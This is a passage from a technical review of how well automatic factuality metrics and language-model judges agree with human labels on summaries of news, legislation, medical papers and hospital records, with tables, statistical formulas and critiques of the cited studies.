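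They sorted the summaries by the age of the system that wrote them. The oldest group comes from systems that predate the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. The middle group comes from early Transformers such as GPT-2, and the newest group comes from BART, T5 and PEGASUS. The table gives balanced accuracy, with a separate threshold for each dataset and age group.

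| Metric | CNN/Daily Mail, oldest | Middle | Newest | XSum, oldest | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 59.7 | 60.1 | 61.6 |
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 59.6 | 65.9 |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3 | 76.5 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 51.4 | 56.1 |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 64.6 | 67.0 |
| ChatGPT, yes or no | 74.3 | 64.5 | 66.2 | 60.1 | 69.2 | 62.6 |
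| ChatGPT, step by step | 66.7 | 60.4 | 49.7 | 50.1 | 60.9 | 56.0 |
| ChatGPT, 0 to 100 | 71.0 | 63.6 | 48.0 | 61.5 | 65.6 | 53.6 |
| ChatGPT, stars | 71.2 | 65.8 | 55.8 | 53.8 | 70.6 | 57.7 |

On CNN/Daily Mail, the average score over these eight metrics and a ninth, DAE, falls from 72.6 for the oldest summaries to 59.8 for the newest. The newer systems make subtler errors than the old ones, which made obvious mistakes such as repeating themselves. QAFactEval drops from first place to fifth. ChatGPT with the step-by-step prompt, which had matched SummaC-Conv on the *SummaC* datasets, does no better than chance.

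An overall average would hide this, since the oldest systems wrote 73 percent of AggreFact's CNN/Daily Mail summaries. Weighted by the number of test summaries, QAFactEval averages 75.6 and SummaC-Conv 76.2, but they are almost nine points apart on the newest summaries. A developer could therefore raise a metric's average just by improving its detection of errors that newer summarisers no longer make.

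The results for XSum are more mixed. Several metrics do best on the newest summaries there, so errors don't always get harder to detect with each generation. Detection rates also differ between collections for the same kind of error. QAFactEval caught 79 percent of the CNN/Daily Mail summaries whose only error was an invented noun phrase, but 55 percent of such XSum summaries.

DAE, an entailment metric that checks the grammatical relations between words, scored highest on the newest XSum summaries (73.1), but its training data included human labels for older XSum summaries. It scored 59.4 on the newest CNN/Daily Mail summaries, so even training on human labels from one news collection evidently doesn't make a metric work well on another.

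AggreFact's newest systems date from 2019 and 2020, and none of its summaries come from a modern language model. The paper recommends labelling summaries from modern language models and extending the tests beyond news.

### Why a threshold may not carry over

Researchers choose a metric's threshold by testing different cut-offs on labelled validation examples and keeping the one that best separates faithful from unfaithful summaries. In AggreFact, every metric that needed a threshold had a higher average threshold for CNN/Daily Mail than for XSum. XSum summaries reword the article more, so even faithful ones get low scores. A threshold from CNN/Daily Mail would therefore reject many faithful XSum summaries, and one from XSum would accept many unfaithful CNN/Daily Mail summaries. Plain-language summaries of hospital records might need a lower threshold for the same reason.

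The choice of threshold can reverse a ranking. A second test used the same summaries and labels from the newest CNN/Daily Mail data, but gave each metric a single threshold for all four datasets involved. QuestEval rose from 63.7 to 70.2 and ranked first, while SummaC-Conv fell from 70.3 to 61.0. The margins of error were three to four points, and QuestEval's lead over the other non-ChatGPT metrics wasn't significant.

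QuestEval may have done better with one threshold than with four tailored ones because some of the datasets are tiny. Only 34 of the newest test summaries come from Polytope. Every metric's score on them is a multiple of 1/34, which suggests that all 34 have the same label, presumably "faithful". If so, balanced accuracy is the share of summaries a metric accepted, which was 6 of 34 for QuestEval and 33 of 34 for SummaC-ZS. Their thresholds were chosen on another 34 summaries. Without Polytope, QuestEval's score in the first test would rise from 63.7 to 66.7.

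*MiniCheck* avoids tuning by setting every threshold at the midpoint of the metric's range, usually 0.5, as a user with no labelled examples might. On the newest CNN/Daily Mail summaries, QAFactEval then scores 54.3 and SummaC-ZS 51.1, about 13 points lower than with a single tuned threshold, while SummaC-Conv gains four points. Although *MiniCheck* reports that tuning makes little difference overall, it can determine whether a particular metric works on a particular dataset.

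### LLM-AggreFact: a wider range of texts

*MiniCheck* introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark with about 13,000 test examples from ten datasets labelled by people. Four of the datasets contain summaries of news articles (the newest CNN/Daily Mail and XSum summaries in AggreFact), interviews or meetings. The other six consist mostly of single sentences or claims from Wikipedia or from answers by language models and search engines.

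The best version of MiniCheck scored 74.7, close to the 75.3 of GPT-4, the strongest judge tested in 2024. It checked the whole test set for 24 cents, compared with $107 for GPT-4. The type of text affected scores more than the choice between these two. On REVEAL, which contains reasoning steps, the 18 checkers scored between 67.7 and 88.8. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions written by specialists, none scored above 60.0.

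The ExpertQA result could be an early sign that checkers fail on specialised text. It could also mean that the labels are wrong, and a 2026 study found reasons to suspect them.

### Do labellers apply the strict rule?

Most benchmarks assume that one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. If labellers follow this rule, a summary's label should equal the minimum of its sentence verdicts (1 for supported, 0 for unsupported). But labellers who go by a general impression may accept a summary that is mostly right, and their labels would then follow the mean. *Averaging Bias* tests this by having five small and medium-sized open language models (Qwen3 in three sizes, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3) judge every sentence separately, then comparing how well the minimum and the mean of their verdicts correlate with the labels for whole summaries.

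The four benchmarks are AggreFact's newest CNN/Daily Mail summaries ("AggreFact-CNN"); multi-sentence texts from the rest of LLM-AggreFact ("AggreFact-Other"); DiverSumm, which consists largely of summaries of long documents; and the summaries generated from CNN/Daily Mail for *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers call a summary suspicious if it is labeled "faithful" but all five judges reject at least one of its sentences. They checked rejected sentences from up to 25 suspicious summaries per benchmark.

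| | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-Other | DiverSumm | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges for which the mean beat the minimum | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Largest lead of the mean | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Suspicious share of summaries labelled faithful | 2% | 40% | 7% | 14% |
| Checked sentences with a real error | 10 of 13 (77%) | 22 of 28 (79%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 24 of 27 (89%) |

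In one confirmed case, a summary said Barcelona were six points clear, but the article said the team's manager was six games from winning the title. Other confirmed errors were scraps of web page text, such as an invitation to click for the latest Manchester United news.

The two benchmarks with the most consistent results are poor evidence about how people label summaries. HaluEval's summary labels are based on where each summary came from, not on human judgement. Li and colleagues had ChatGPT write 10,000 false summaries and treated the original highlights as faithful. People labelled only a separate set of chat responses. The confirmed errors in HaluEval therefore show that newspaper highlights contain unsupported text, as Fabbri and colleagues had already found.

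AggreFact-Other has human labels, but more than half of its texts are ExpertQA answers. The researchers marked 54 percent of a sample of its sentences as fragments or too unclear to judge. For two of the five judges, the highest sentence verdict correlated better with the labels than the mean did. A text isn't faithful just because one of its sentences is, so something other than averaging must affect this result.

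Errors by the judges are another problem, because one wrongly rejected sentence changes the minimum completely and the mean only a little. The study gives formulas for this effect. Suppose each summary has $M$ sentences, each sentence is faithful with probability $p$, and labellers apply the strict rule without fail. With a perfect judge, the minimum has a correlation of 1 with the labels, and the mean has

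$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{M p^{M-1}}{1 + p + \dots + p^{M-1}}}$$

For three sentences and $p = 0.9$, this is already 0.95. If the judge gets 10 percent of sentences wrong, the formulas give 0.586 for the minimum and 0.592 for the mean, so the mean does better even though the labellers made no mistakes.

The test is therefore valid only if the judges' error rate stays below a limit, which the study puts at 17.5 percent of sentences for AggreFact-CNN and 32.2 percent for AggreFact-Other. For the other two benchmarks, any judge better than chance suffices. The researchers labelled 25 summaries from each benchmark by hand and found that the judges' error rates were 12 to 16 percent on AggreFact-CNN and 14 to 29 percent on AggreFact-Other. In the paper's detailed results, the confidence intervals of all five judges on AggreFact-CNN extend to between 22 and 26 percent, which contradicts its statement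 that the intervals also lie below the limits.

The manual checks were also small, covering 78 rejected sentences in total. The researchers reviewed these themselves, though without seeing the judges' verdicts or the original labels.

The study also used two datasets with better labels, TofuEval and MSumBench, in which people had labelled individual sentences. The researchers split each sentence into about five claims. The mean of the claim verdicts beat the minimum in all ten comparisons, by up to 0.16. One sentence labelled faithful cited Resolution 20-0386 when the source had 21-0386, an error that would matter in a legal summary. But the reviewers confirmed only 9 of the 20 suspicious sentences they checked, and splitting sentences gives a judge more chances to make a mistake, which can make the minimum wrong even if it happens only once.

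Averaging is plausible but unproven for news summaries. The mean's small lead on AggreFact-CNN doesn't rule it out, because in the study's simulation the mean leads by only 0.03 even when 60 percent of the labels come from people who accept a summary if at least half of its sentences are right.

### What follows from a good score on news

Even if labellers overlook single errors, that can't explain why metrics score so poorly on the newest summaries. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 summaries are unfaithful and the labellers miss 30 of them. A perfect metric would flag all 100, and the 30 that the labellers missed would count as false alarms. Its balanced accuracy would still be 98.4 percent, but its correlation with the labels would fall to 0.82. Averaging could therefore distort studies that report correlations more than those that report balanced accuracy. It could also favour metrics that average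 their sentence scores, such as SummaC-ZS, over stricter ones.

The opposite mistake, rejecting faithful summaries, lowers balanced accuracy more. If the labellers caught all 100 unfaithful summaries but wrongly rejected 30 faithful ones, the perfect metric would score 88.5 percent. Either mistake would have to be far more common than in these examples to bring a good metric down to 60 percent.

Agreement with human labels on news can show that a metric detects the errors particular summarisers make on short articles, and there is little reason to use a metric that can't beat a simple measure of copying even there. But good agreement on news doesn't establish a threshold for other kinds of text, and it may not hold for a different summariser. A hospital that wants to check discharge summaries would need labelled summaries of its own records, written by the system it uses, and labelling them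 may require medical knowledge that news annotators lack.

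## Expert labels on news, legal and medical summaries

Ramprasad and colleagues made the most direct comparison of factuality metrics across domains. They had experts label summaries of news articles, US bills and medical research papers, and ran the same four metrics on all three groups. Every metric's scores agreed with the expert labels much less on bills than on news, and hardly at all on medical papers. GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL, two models in use in 2023, wrote the summaries, so results might differ for newer models.

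Ramprasad and colleagues drew 50 documents at random for each domain: news articles from CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, bills from BillSum, and papers from PubMed, a database of medical literature. Both models summarised every document from the same one-line prompt, giving 100 summaries per domain. Two linguists labelled the news summaries, two attorneys labelled the bill summaries, and two doctors labelled the medical summaries. The labels cost about $3,000, and they name this cost as the main obstacle to collecting more.

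The experts marked every summary sentence containing information they could not find in the source or readily infer from it, so even true additions counted as errors. A summary's label was the share of its sentences that they marked, and the table gives the Spearman correlation between these labels and each metric's scores. The last row is a simple measure of copying rather than factuality. It uses the share of a summary's three-word sequences that also occur in the source.

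| | News | Bills | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| QuestEval | 0.45 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Copied three-word sequences | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.16 |

The comparison did not include QAGS, ChatGPT judges or trained checkers such as AlignScore.

Ramprasad and colleagues warn that the PubMed summaries contained too few errors for a reliable test. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024), in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, therefore overstate the result when they cite these figures as showing no correlation with human judgement in the biomedical domain.

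### What 100 summaries can show

A correlation computed from 100 summaries is only an estimate. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, give the standard formula for its margin of error. For a Spearman correlation $r$ from $n$ summaries, the 95 percent interval runs between

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{arctanh}(r) \pm 1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{1 + r^2/2}{n-3}}\right)$$

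For QAFactEval on news, $\operatorname{arctanh}(0.58)$ is 0.66 and the term after the ± sign is 0.22. Converting the limits, 0.45 and 0.88, back with tanh gives an interval from 0.42 to 0.71. The intervals for bills and PubMed are 0.07 to 0.45 and −0.11 to 0.28, respectively.

QAFactEval's gap between news and bills is about 2.6 standard errors, which would happen by chance roughly once in 100 such comparisons. The gaps for QuestEval and SummaC-Conv are also significant at the 5 percent level, and the gap for SummaC-ZS falls just short. QAFactEval's gap between bills and PubMed is only 1.3 standard errors, so there's no good evidence that it did worse on medical papers than on bills.

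These intervals are probably too narrow. The formula treats the 100 summaries as independent, but every article has two summaries. If each pair carried no more information than a single summary, the interval for bills would widen to between −0.01 and 0.51, and the difference from news would no longer be significant. The formula also assumes normally distributed scores, which Deutsch and colleagues did not find in their summarisation data. They recommend repeatedly resampling both articles and summarisers instead, but two summarisers are too few for that.

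### Rare errors and uncertain labels

The news summaries had the most errors, which surprised Ramprasad and colleagues:

| | News | Bills | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences per summary | 3.4 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Marked sentences per summary | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Same verdict from both experts on a summary | 80% | 72% | 85% |
| Agreement beyond chance on summaries (Cohen's kappa) | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
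| Agreement beyond chance on sentences (Cohen's kappa) | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

The two doctors gave the same verdict most often, but mainly because both accepted nearly every summary. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, and the size of the correction depends on how often each expert finds an error. The summary-level agreement rate and kappa can therefore be used to estimate how many summaries the experts rejected. Assuming that both experts in a domain rejected equally many, each linguist found an error in about 35 of the 100 summaries, each attorney in 33 and each doctor in 10. The two linguists both rejected 25 of the same summaries, the two attorneys 19 and the two doctors only about two.

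Rare errors lower a correlation even if the metric is as good as ever. Suppose that a share $p$ of the summaries is unfaithful, and that the metric's average scores for faithful and unfaithful summaries are $d$ standard deviations apart. Pearson's correlation with yes-or-no labels is then

$$r = \frac{d\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{1 + d^2\,p(1-p)}}$$

With $d = 1.5$ and 35 percent of summaries unfaithful, $r$ is 0.58, the same as QAFactEval's result on news. At 33 percent $r$ is still 0.58, so a lower error rate explains none of the drop on bills. At 10 percent it falls to 0.41, which explains only part of the drop on PubMed. *CHI* (2026) describes the same effect in SummEval's news summaries, most of which have the top rating for consistency.

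Disagreement between the experts lowers the correlation further, because no metric can predict a verdict that depends on who gave it. For labels averaged over two experts whose agreement is $\kappa$, a standard approximation is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{\frac{2\kappa}{1+\kappa}}$$

By this formula, even a perfect metric would reach only 0.85 on news, 0.73 on bills and 0.51 on PubMed. The next table applies both corrections to a hypothetical metric that is as good in every domain as QAFactEval was on news. The figures are rough because the actual labels were shares of sentences rather than yes-or-no judgments.

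| | News | Bills | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected after allowing for rare errors | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Expected after also allowing for disagreement | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Observed for QAFactEval | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 95% interval | 0.42 to 0.71 | 0.07 to 0.45 | −0.11 to 0.28 |

The expected value for PubMed lies inside the interval, so QAFactEval might work as well on medical papers as on news, but this test could not have shown it. For bills, the expected value of 0.50 is just above the interval, but using the experts' agreement on sentences instead of summaries lowers it to 0.35, which is within the interval. Disagreement between the attorneys could account for anything from a quarter to three quarters of the drop on bills.

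A study of hotel advertising shows how much label quality can matter. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) tests metrics on "highlights", one-sentence summaries that a language model wrote from hotel descriptions and reviews. Each of 120 highlights had labels from about 20 people, all of whom had passed an attention check. In a separate set of 496, two online workers per highlight marked the exact words they considered wrong. Only 24 percent of these workers passed the attention checks, and when hotel experts reviewed a sample of the marked passages, they found no error in slightly over half.

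| | About 20 labels per highlight | 2 labels per highlight |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model (ModernBERT) | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Share of words found in the source | 0.63 | 0.17 |

The same metrics lost two thirds or more of their correlation on the same kind of text. The labelling tasks also differed, so poor labels may not be the only cause. Schmidtová and colleagues noticed that false marks were more common for long hotel descriptions. They suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a detail in the text marked it as an error. The attorneys and doctors had far more to search through, although they were also better qualified and better paid.

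### Length and vocabulary

Ramprasad and colleagues used only source documents of fewer than 4,096 tokens, or about 3,100 words, so very long inputs can't explain the drop on bills, but moderate length still could. The bills averaged 78 sentences and the papers 80, compared with 26 for the news articles, which gives SummaC-ZS about three times as many chances of a false match. The best metrics in *TRUE* also did worse on longer sources.

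There is little evidence for the obvious explanation, specialised vocabulary. Dai and colleagues suggest that question-answering metrics do worse outside news because they start by picking out names, and tools for recognising the important terms of a specialised field may not exist. This can't be the main reason for these results, because QAFactEval uses noun phrases in general, and SummaC-Conv, which doesn't pick out names at all, lost almost as much between news and bills (0.29, compared with 0.31 for QAFactEval).

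A smaller medical study also found low correlations, although its texts were short and not very technical. *Revisiting Automatic Question Summarization Evaluation in the Biomedical Domain* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used 500 questions that patients had sent to doctors online, with an average length of 78 words. Students with a biomedical background rated five summaries of each question, four from language models and one reference summary. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the specialist knowledge needed to summarise the questions at about 1.5 on average. The average consistency rating was only about 3.2 out of 5, so errors were not rare. The highest correlation between any metric and the consistency ratings was 0.25.

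This result provides little evidence about the factuality metrics, because Yuan and colleagues tested none of them. They mostly tested measures that compare a summary with a reference summary, such as ROUGE and BERTScore. The reference summaries were themselves rated only 3.3 for consistency, and a summary that repeats an error from the reference scores higher for it. All five sources of summaries also had nearly the same average rating, so a measure couldn't do better by distinguishing good systems from bad ones.

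One small test of vocabulary used BERTScore with two language models. BERTScore correlated slightly less with the consistency ratings when it used SciBERT, which was trained on scientific papers (0.19 and 0.21 for two sets of ratings), than when it used the general model RoBERTa (0.21 and 0.22). Training on scientific text evidently didn't help with patients' questions, which are closer to everyday English than to a journal article, but it might help more with clinical notes.

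### Copying did as well as the metrics

The count of copied three-word sequences correlated more strongly with the experts' labels than any metric did, in every domain. The margins are small, and 100 summaries are too few to show that the count is the better measure. But the count can't be used to distinguish a correct number from an incorrect one, and it requires no language model, whereas each metric requires at least one.

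In the faulty council summary from the first section, 5 of the 15 three-word sequences also occur in the source, which gives it a score of 0.33. Correcting the percentage raises the score to 0.47. The faithful rewording that begins "Councillors voted for a spending plan" shares no three-word sequence with the source and scores 0. This kind of score can agree with experts only if the summarisers make most of their errors where they depart from the source's wording.

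This result could mean that the metrics respond mostly to copying, or that they check facts properly in summaries where copying and faithfulness happen to go together. Telling these apart requires the correlation between each metric's scores and the amount of copying, which Ramprasad and colleagues don't report. If that correlation were 0.7 for SummaC-Conv on news, for example, controlling for copying would reduce the metric's correlation with the labels from 0.59 to 0.29.

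Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, measured this for two other metrics on the SummEval summaries. FactCC had a correlation of 0.36 with human ratings but 0.59 with the average length of copied passages. For DAE, the metric that checks grammatical relations, the figures were 0.38 and 0.76. They also tested how often each measure put two summarisation systems in the right order of faithfulness. One comparison covered all the systems, and another only those that were faithful (rated above 4.5 out of 5) while copying relatively little:

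| | All pairs | Faithful systems that copy less |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of copied passages | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| Checker trained to ignore copying | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Among the systems that copy less, every measure did worse than chance except the last, a checker that Durmus and colleagues trained to judge faithfulness while penalising internal information that could be used to predict copying. Its better results show that dependence on copying comes partly from how a measure is trained. QAFactEval and SummaC were not in this test, but in a later stress test by Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, QuestEval and SummaC-Conv also did much worse on summaries where surface features failed to predict faithfulness.

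Copying was a poorer guide outside news, with a score of 0.38 on bills compared with 0.61 on news, possibly because the types of error differed. The news summaries contained more extrinsic errors, which usually bring in new words. Errors in summaries of bills and papers more often misstated something in the source, and such errors can reuse its words. In an invented example, a bill that amends a law by "striking '30 days' and inserting '60 days'" is summarized as giving applicants 30 days. The wrong number appears in the bill, so a count of shared words can't detect the error, and an entailment model that relies on shared words might also miss it. Copying can mislead in medicine as well, for instance if a hospital summary repeats an old medication list word for word.

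Ramprasad and colleagues suggest that the models added more to news summaries because they had seen more news in training. Given only a title, both models could reproduce more of a news article than of a bill or a paper. The XSum collection may be another reason. XSum articles lack their opening sentence, so they start in the middle of the story. In one example, the summary gives the name of the writer of a book about autism as "Jeffrey Silberman". His first name is Steve, and an annotator objected that the article never gives it. Some of the high agreement on news may therefore come from errors that the missing sentence made more likely and that any comparison of words would detect.

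Differences between the two summarisers could also have affected the correlations. Flan-T5 made more errors than GPT-3.5 overall, so a metric could correlate better with the expert labels just by scoring Flan-T5's summaries lower. On PubMed, Flan-T5 also copied the most, so a measure that rewards copying would favour the less reliable summariser. This might partly explain why copying had a correlation of only 0.16 there. Separate correlations for each model would settle this, but with 50 summaries each, they would be even less precise.

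### Newer summarisers and language-model judges

Correlations on medical text have also been low for summarisers newer than those of 2023. *Faithful by Design* (2026) tested entailment scores on summaries of clinical trials by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On 51 human-rated summaries, the best of three scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.30 with overall faithfulness. The formula above gives an interval of 0.02 to 0.54, wide enough to include SummaC-ZS's results on both bills and news. The scores agreed least with the ratings for unsupported claims, which are the most important errors for a faithfulness check to find.

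Metric performance also varies widely when whole systems are compared instead of individual summaries. *UniSumEval* (2024), which covers nine domains, reports system-level correlations for MiniCheck that range from −0.90 in one domain to 0.71 in another. It also reports negative system-level correlations for QAFactEval and SummaC-Conv in most domains.

Language-model judges seem to vary less between domains. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes MSumBench, a dataset with 1,200 English summaries of news, government reports, PubMed papers and three kinds of conversation. Scores from four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had Pearson correlations of 0.55 to 0.67 with human faithfulness labels. The judges scored 86 to 88 out of 100 for stability across domains, though this measure also includes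 agreement on completeness and conciseness.

That is encouraging, but the test was easier than the one with attorneys and doctors. People judged only 12 percent of mT5's English sentences faithful, compared with 78 to 89 percent for the other seven summarisers, so a judge could raise its correlation considerably just by recognising mT5's output. The labels also came from online workers, who read arguments written by Llama 3.1 for and against each sentence before deciding. Even with this help, their agreement was 0.46 on medical papers and 0.67 on news.

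The hotel study is less favourable to LLM judges because Schmidtová and colleagues examined the errors the judges marked as well as a correlation. Across the 496 highlights, GPT-4o marked 556 errors, while the two groups of online workers marked 320 and 315. Even among the workers' marks, about half were false. GPT-4o also often gave nonsensical reasons. Gemma 3 marked only 178 errors, and o3-mini marked very few, though those were accurate. Telling the models to be more lenient and giving them an example of a correct highlight made them mark more errors.

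## Clinicians' labels on hospital summaries

In *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization*, Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2023) asked clinicians to label machine-written summaries of hospital stays. Metrics trained on news had an average correlation of about 0.50 with these labels, compared with near zero on PubMed papers. The study varied the amount of source text and the metrics' training separately, and measured how much of the agreement could come from copying.

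### The summaries and the labels

The hospital course is the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during a patient's stay and why. Adams and colleagues trained a Longformer Encoder-Decoder model to write it, using 82,000 admissions to Columbia University Irving Medical Center in New York between 2010 and 2014. The model accepts at most 16,384 tokens, so a smaller model first selected the 100 most relevant sections of each record.

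The test set consists of 29 summaries with 245 sentences, based on 703 notes. The researchers chose only patients with HIV because such patients often have several other conditions and complicated stays. They left out the admissions with the most and the fewest notes.

Six clinicians (two attending physicians, three residents and a fellow) checked the summaries, using a program that could find every mention of a term in the notes. In each summary, they judged about 27 elements that the researchers had marked in advance. These were mostly diagnoses, drugs and procedures, along with actions such as "discharged to home".

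| Verdict | Share of elements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect details | 11% | Gives the wrong reason for an antibiotic |
| Missing details | 3% | Reports that a patient walked independently, but not that he needed a walker |
| Not in notes | 4% | Mentions a follow-up visit that no note mentions |
| Any error | 18% | |

Incorrect details correspond to intrinsic errors, and inventions to extrinsic ones. Missing details are omissions that make a statement misleading. The clinicians rated 57 percent of the incorrect details and 37 percent of the missing ones as critical, meaning they could harm the patient's treatment. That is about two critical errors per summary, not counting inventions, which the clinicians didn't grade.

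Each sentence's label was the share of its elements with any error, so a sentence with one wrong element out of three got 0.33. Adams and colleagues compared these labels with metric scores using Pearson's correlation. They don't report how often the clinicians agreed with one another, so it is unclear how high a correlation a perfect metric could reach.

The main metrics were BARTScore, BERTScore, SummaC-Conv and CTC, which estimates how many of a summary's words are made up. The study included no question-answering metrics or language-model judges. In the thesis that includes the study, *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record*, Adams (2024) argues that question-generation tools don't work on clinical text because its sentence structure is so different.

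The paper gives conflicting figures for the length of the records. The text gives about 30,000 tokens in one place and fewer than 20,000 in another, while a table gives 18,400 for the training admissions and 11,700 for the 29 test admissions. The 11,700 figure is probably right for the test, since the table also lists 24 notes per test admission, which matches 703 notes for 29 patients. The 30,000 figure might count pieces of words where the table counts whole words, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. In any case, the test records were more than ten times as long as an average CNN article.

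### One sentence of evidence or the whole record

Adams and colleagues tested 42 versions of the metrics with different amounts of source text. For each summary sentence, a selection method picked the source sentences that the metric would see. The full results are in the preprint by Adams and colleagues:

| Selection method | Source sentences | Average correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
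| Add sentences while word overlap improves | 1.1 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Add sentences while similarity of meaning improves | 1.8 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Five sentences with the most word overlap | 5.0 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Five sentences most similar in meaning | 5.0 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Section with the most word overlap | 13.2 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| All sentences that share a medical concept | 15.3 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
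| Full source | 921.2 | 0.09 | −0.17 | 0.46 |

The first method starts with the source sentence that shares the most words with the summary sentence, and adds another only if that increases the overlap. For example, if the summary sentence is "Started ceftriaxone for pneumonia" and two notes read "Started ceftriaxone" and "Chest X-ray shows pneumonia", the method picks the first note and then the second, which adds the word "pneumonia". However, the method selected an average of 1.1 sentences, so it almost always stopped after one.

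Adams and colleagues conclude that using the full source is harmful as well as unnecessary, but few of the metrics can have received the full source. If a record exceeded a metric's input limit, the researchers filled the available space with the sentences that had the most word overlap. BARTScore's limit of 1,024 tokens fits about 80 of the 921 sentences, so evidently even an input much shorter than the full record can make a metric less reliable.

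Individual metrics also varied widely around the average of 0.09. A clinical version of BERTScore reached 0.46 with the full source. BERTScore matches each summary word to the most similar source word, which may make it less sensitive to irrelevant text. CTC wasn't run on the full source, so the averages of 0.46 and 0.09 cover slightly different sets of metrics.

Scoring one summary sentence at a time also raised BERTScore's correlation from 0.36 to 0.46 and BARTScore's from 0.44 to 0.52, although the whole-summary version of BARTScore used a different model. The amount of source text used to train a metric mattered less than the amount provided for scoring.

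These results strongly support evidence selection, but the best method may have worked partly because the summaries copied so much from the source. If a metric is given only the source sentence that shares the most words with the summary sentence, its score will depend heavily on how closely the two match. The method that looked for shared medical concepts could match the brand name Rocephin to ceftriaxone, yet it did worse than simple word overlap. That ranking might change for plain-language summaries, where word overlap could easily pick the wrong evidence.

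### Clinical training lowered the correlations

Adams and colleagues compared the news-trained metrics with two clinical versions. The first, "tuned", learned from the hospital courses that doctors had written for 2,700 HIV admissions. The second, "pre-trained and tuned", also started from a model trained on medical text. The average correlation fell from 0.501 for the news-trained metrics to 0.478 and 0.468 for the clinical versions.

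The researchers attribute this to copying, which they measured as coverage, the share of a sentence's words that come from the source. Coverage alone had a correlation of 0.457 with the clinicians' labels, about the same as SummaC-Conv (0.453). They also found that the clinical versions depended less on copying than the news-trained ones.

The size of that dependence can be estimated from another experiment, in which they averaged each metric's score with coverage after putting both on a common scale. If the two have equal weight, the combined correlation with the labels is

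$$r_{\text{combined}} = \frac{r_{\text{metric}} + r_{\text{coverage}}}{\sqrt{2(1+\rho)}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the metric and coverage. Adding coverage to the news-trained BARTScore barely changed its correlation, from 0.539 to 0.542, which implies that $\rho$ is about 0.69. The partial correlation formula from the section on news labels then gives 0.35 for BARTScore's agreement with clinicians when copying is held constant. The last two columns of the table contain such estimates:

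| Metric | Training | Correlation with clinicians | With coverage added | Correlation with copying (estimate) | With clinicians, copying held constant (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | News | 0.539 | 0.542 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| | Tuned | 0.522 | 0.547 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| | Pre-trained and tuned | 0.516 | 0.547 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| CTC | News | 0.507 | 0.522 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| | Tuned | 0.462 | 0.523 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
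| | Pre-trained and tuned | 0.439 | 0.514 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Entailment | News (SummaC-Conv) | 0.453 | 0.524 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| | Medical | 0.450 | 0.535 | 0.44 | 0.31 |

These estimates are rough because they assume that each metric used the same source sentences with and without coverage. The paper's formula also divides by the variance, although dividing by the standard deviation would give equal weights. The variance may be a misprint.

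If the estimates are about right, the metrics detect more than copying, but copying accounts for a good part of their agreement with clinicians. Clinical training made BARTScore depend less on copying without changing the rest of its agreement with clinicians. The result is better than the raw correlations suggest, especially since the clinical versions used a smaller model than the news version.

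To see what happens when summaries copy less, Adams and colleagues looked at the quarter of sentences with the lowest coverage. The order reversed there, with BARTScore's correlation at 0.30 for the news version, 0.42 for the tuned version and 0.43 for the one also pre-trained on medical text. But this quarter contains only about 61 of the 245 sentences. The 95 percent intervals are roughly 0.05 to 0.51 for the lowest correlation and 0.20 to 0.62 for the highest, and the paper reports no test of the difference.

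### What doctors' summaries teach a metric

The clinical versions of the metrics depended less on copying because they were trained on doctors' hospital courses, which copied less from the notes than the machine's summaries they later scored. In the hospital courses, 88 percent of the words came from the notes, compared with 95 percent in the machine's summaries, which also copied much longer passages.

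A second problem with doctors' summaries as training data is that the notes often don't support them. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split 200 doctors' discharge summaries into 33,522 facts and look for each one in the earlier notes. The model found support for only 18.8 percent of them, compared with 65.4 and 63.5 percent of the facts in summaries written by two language models.

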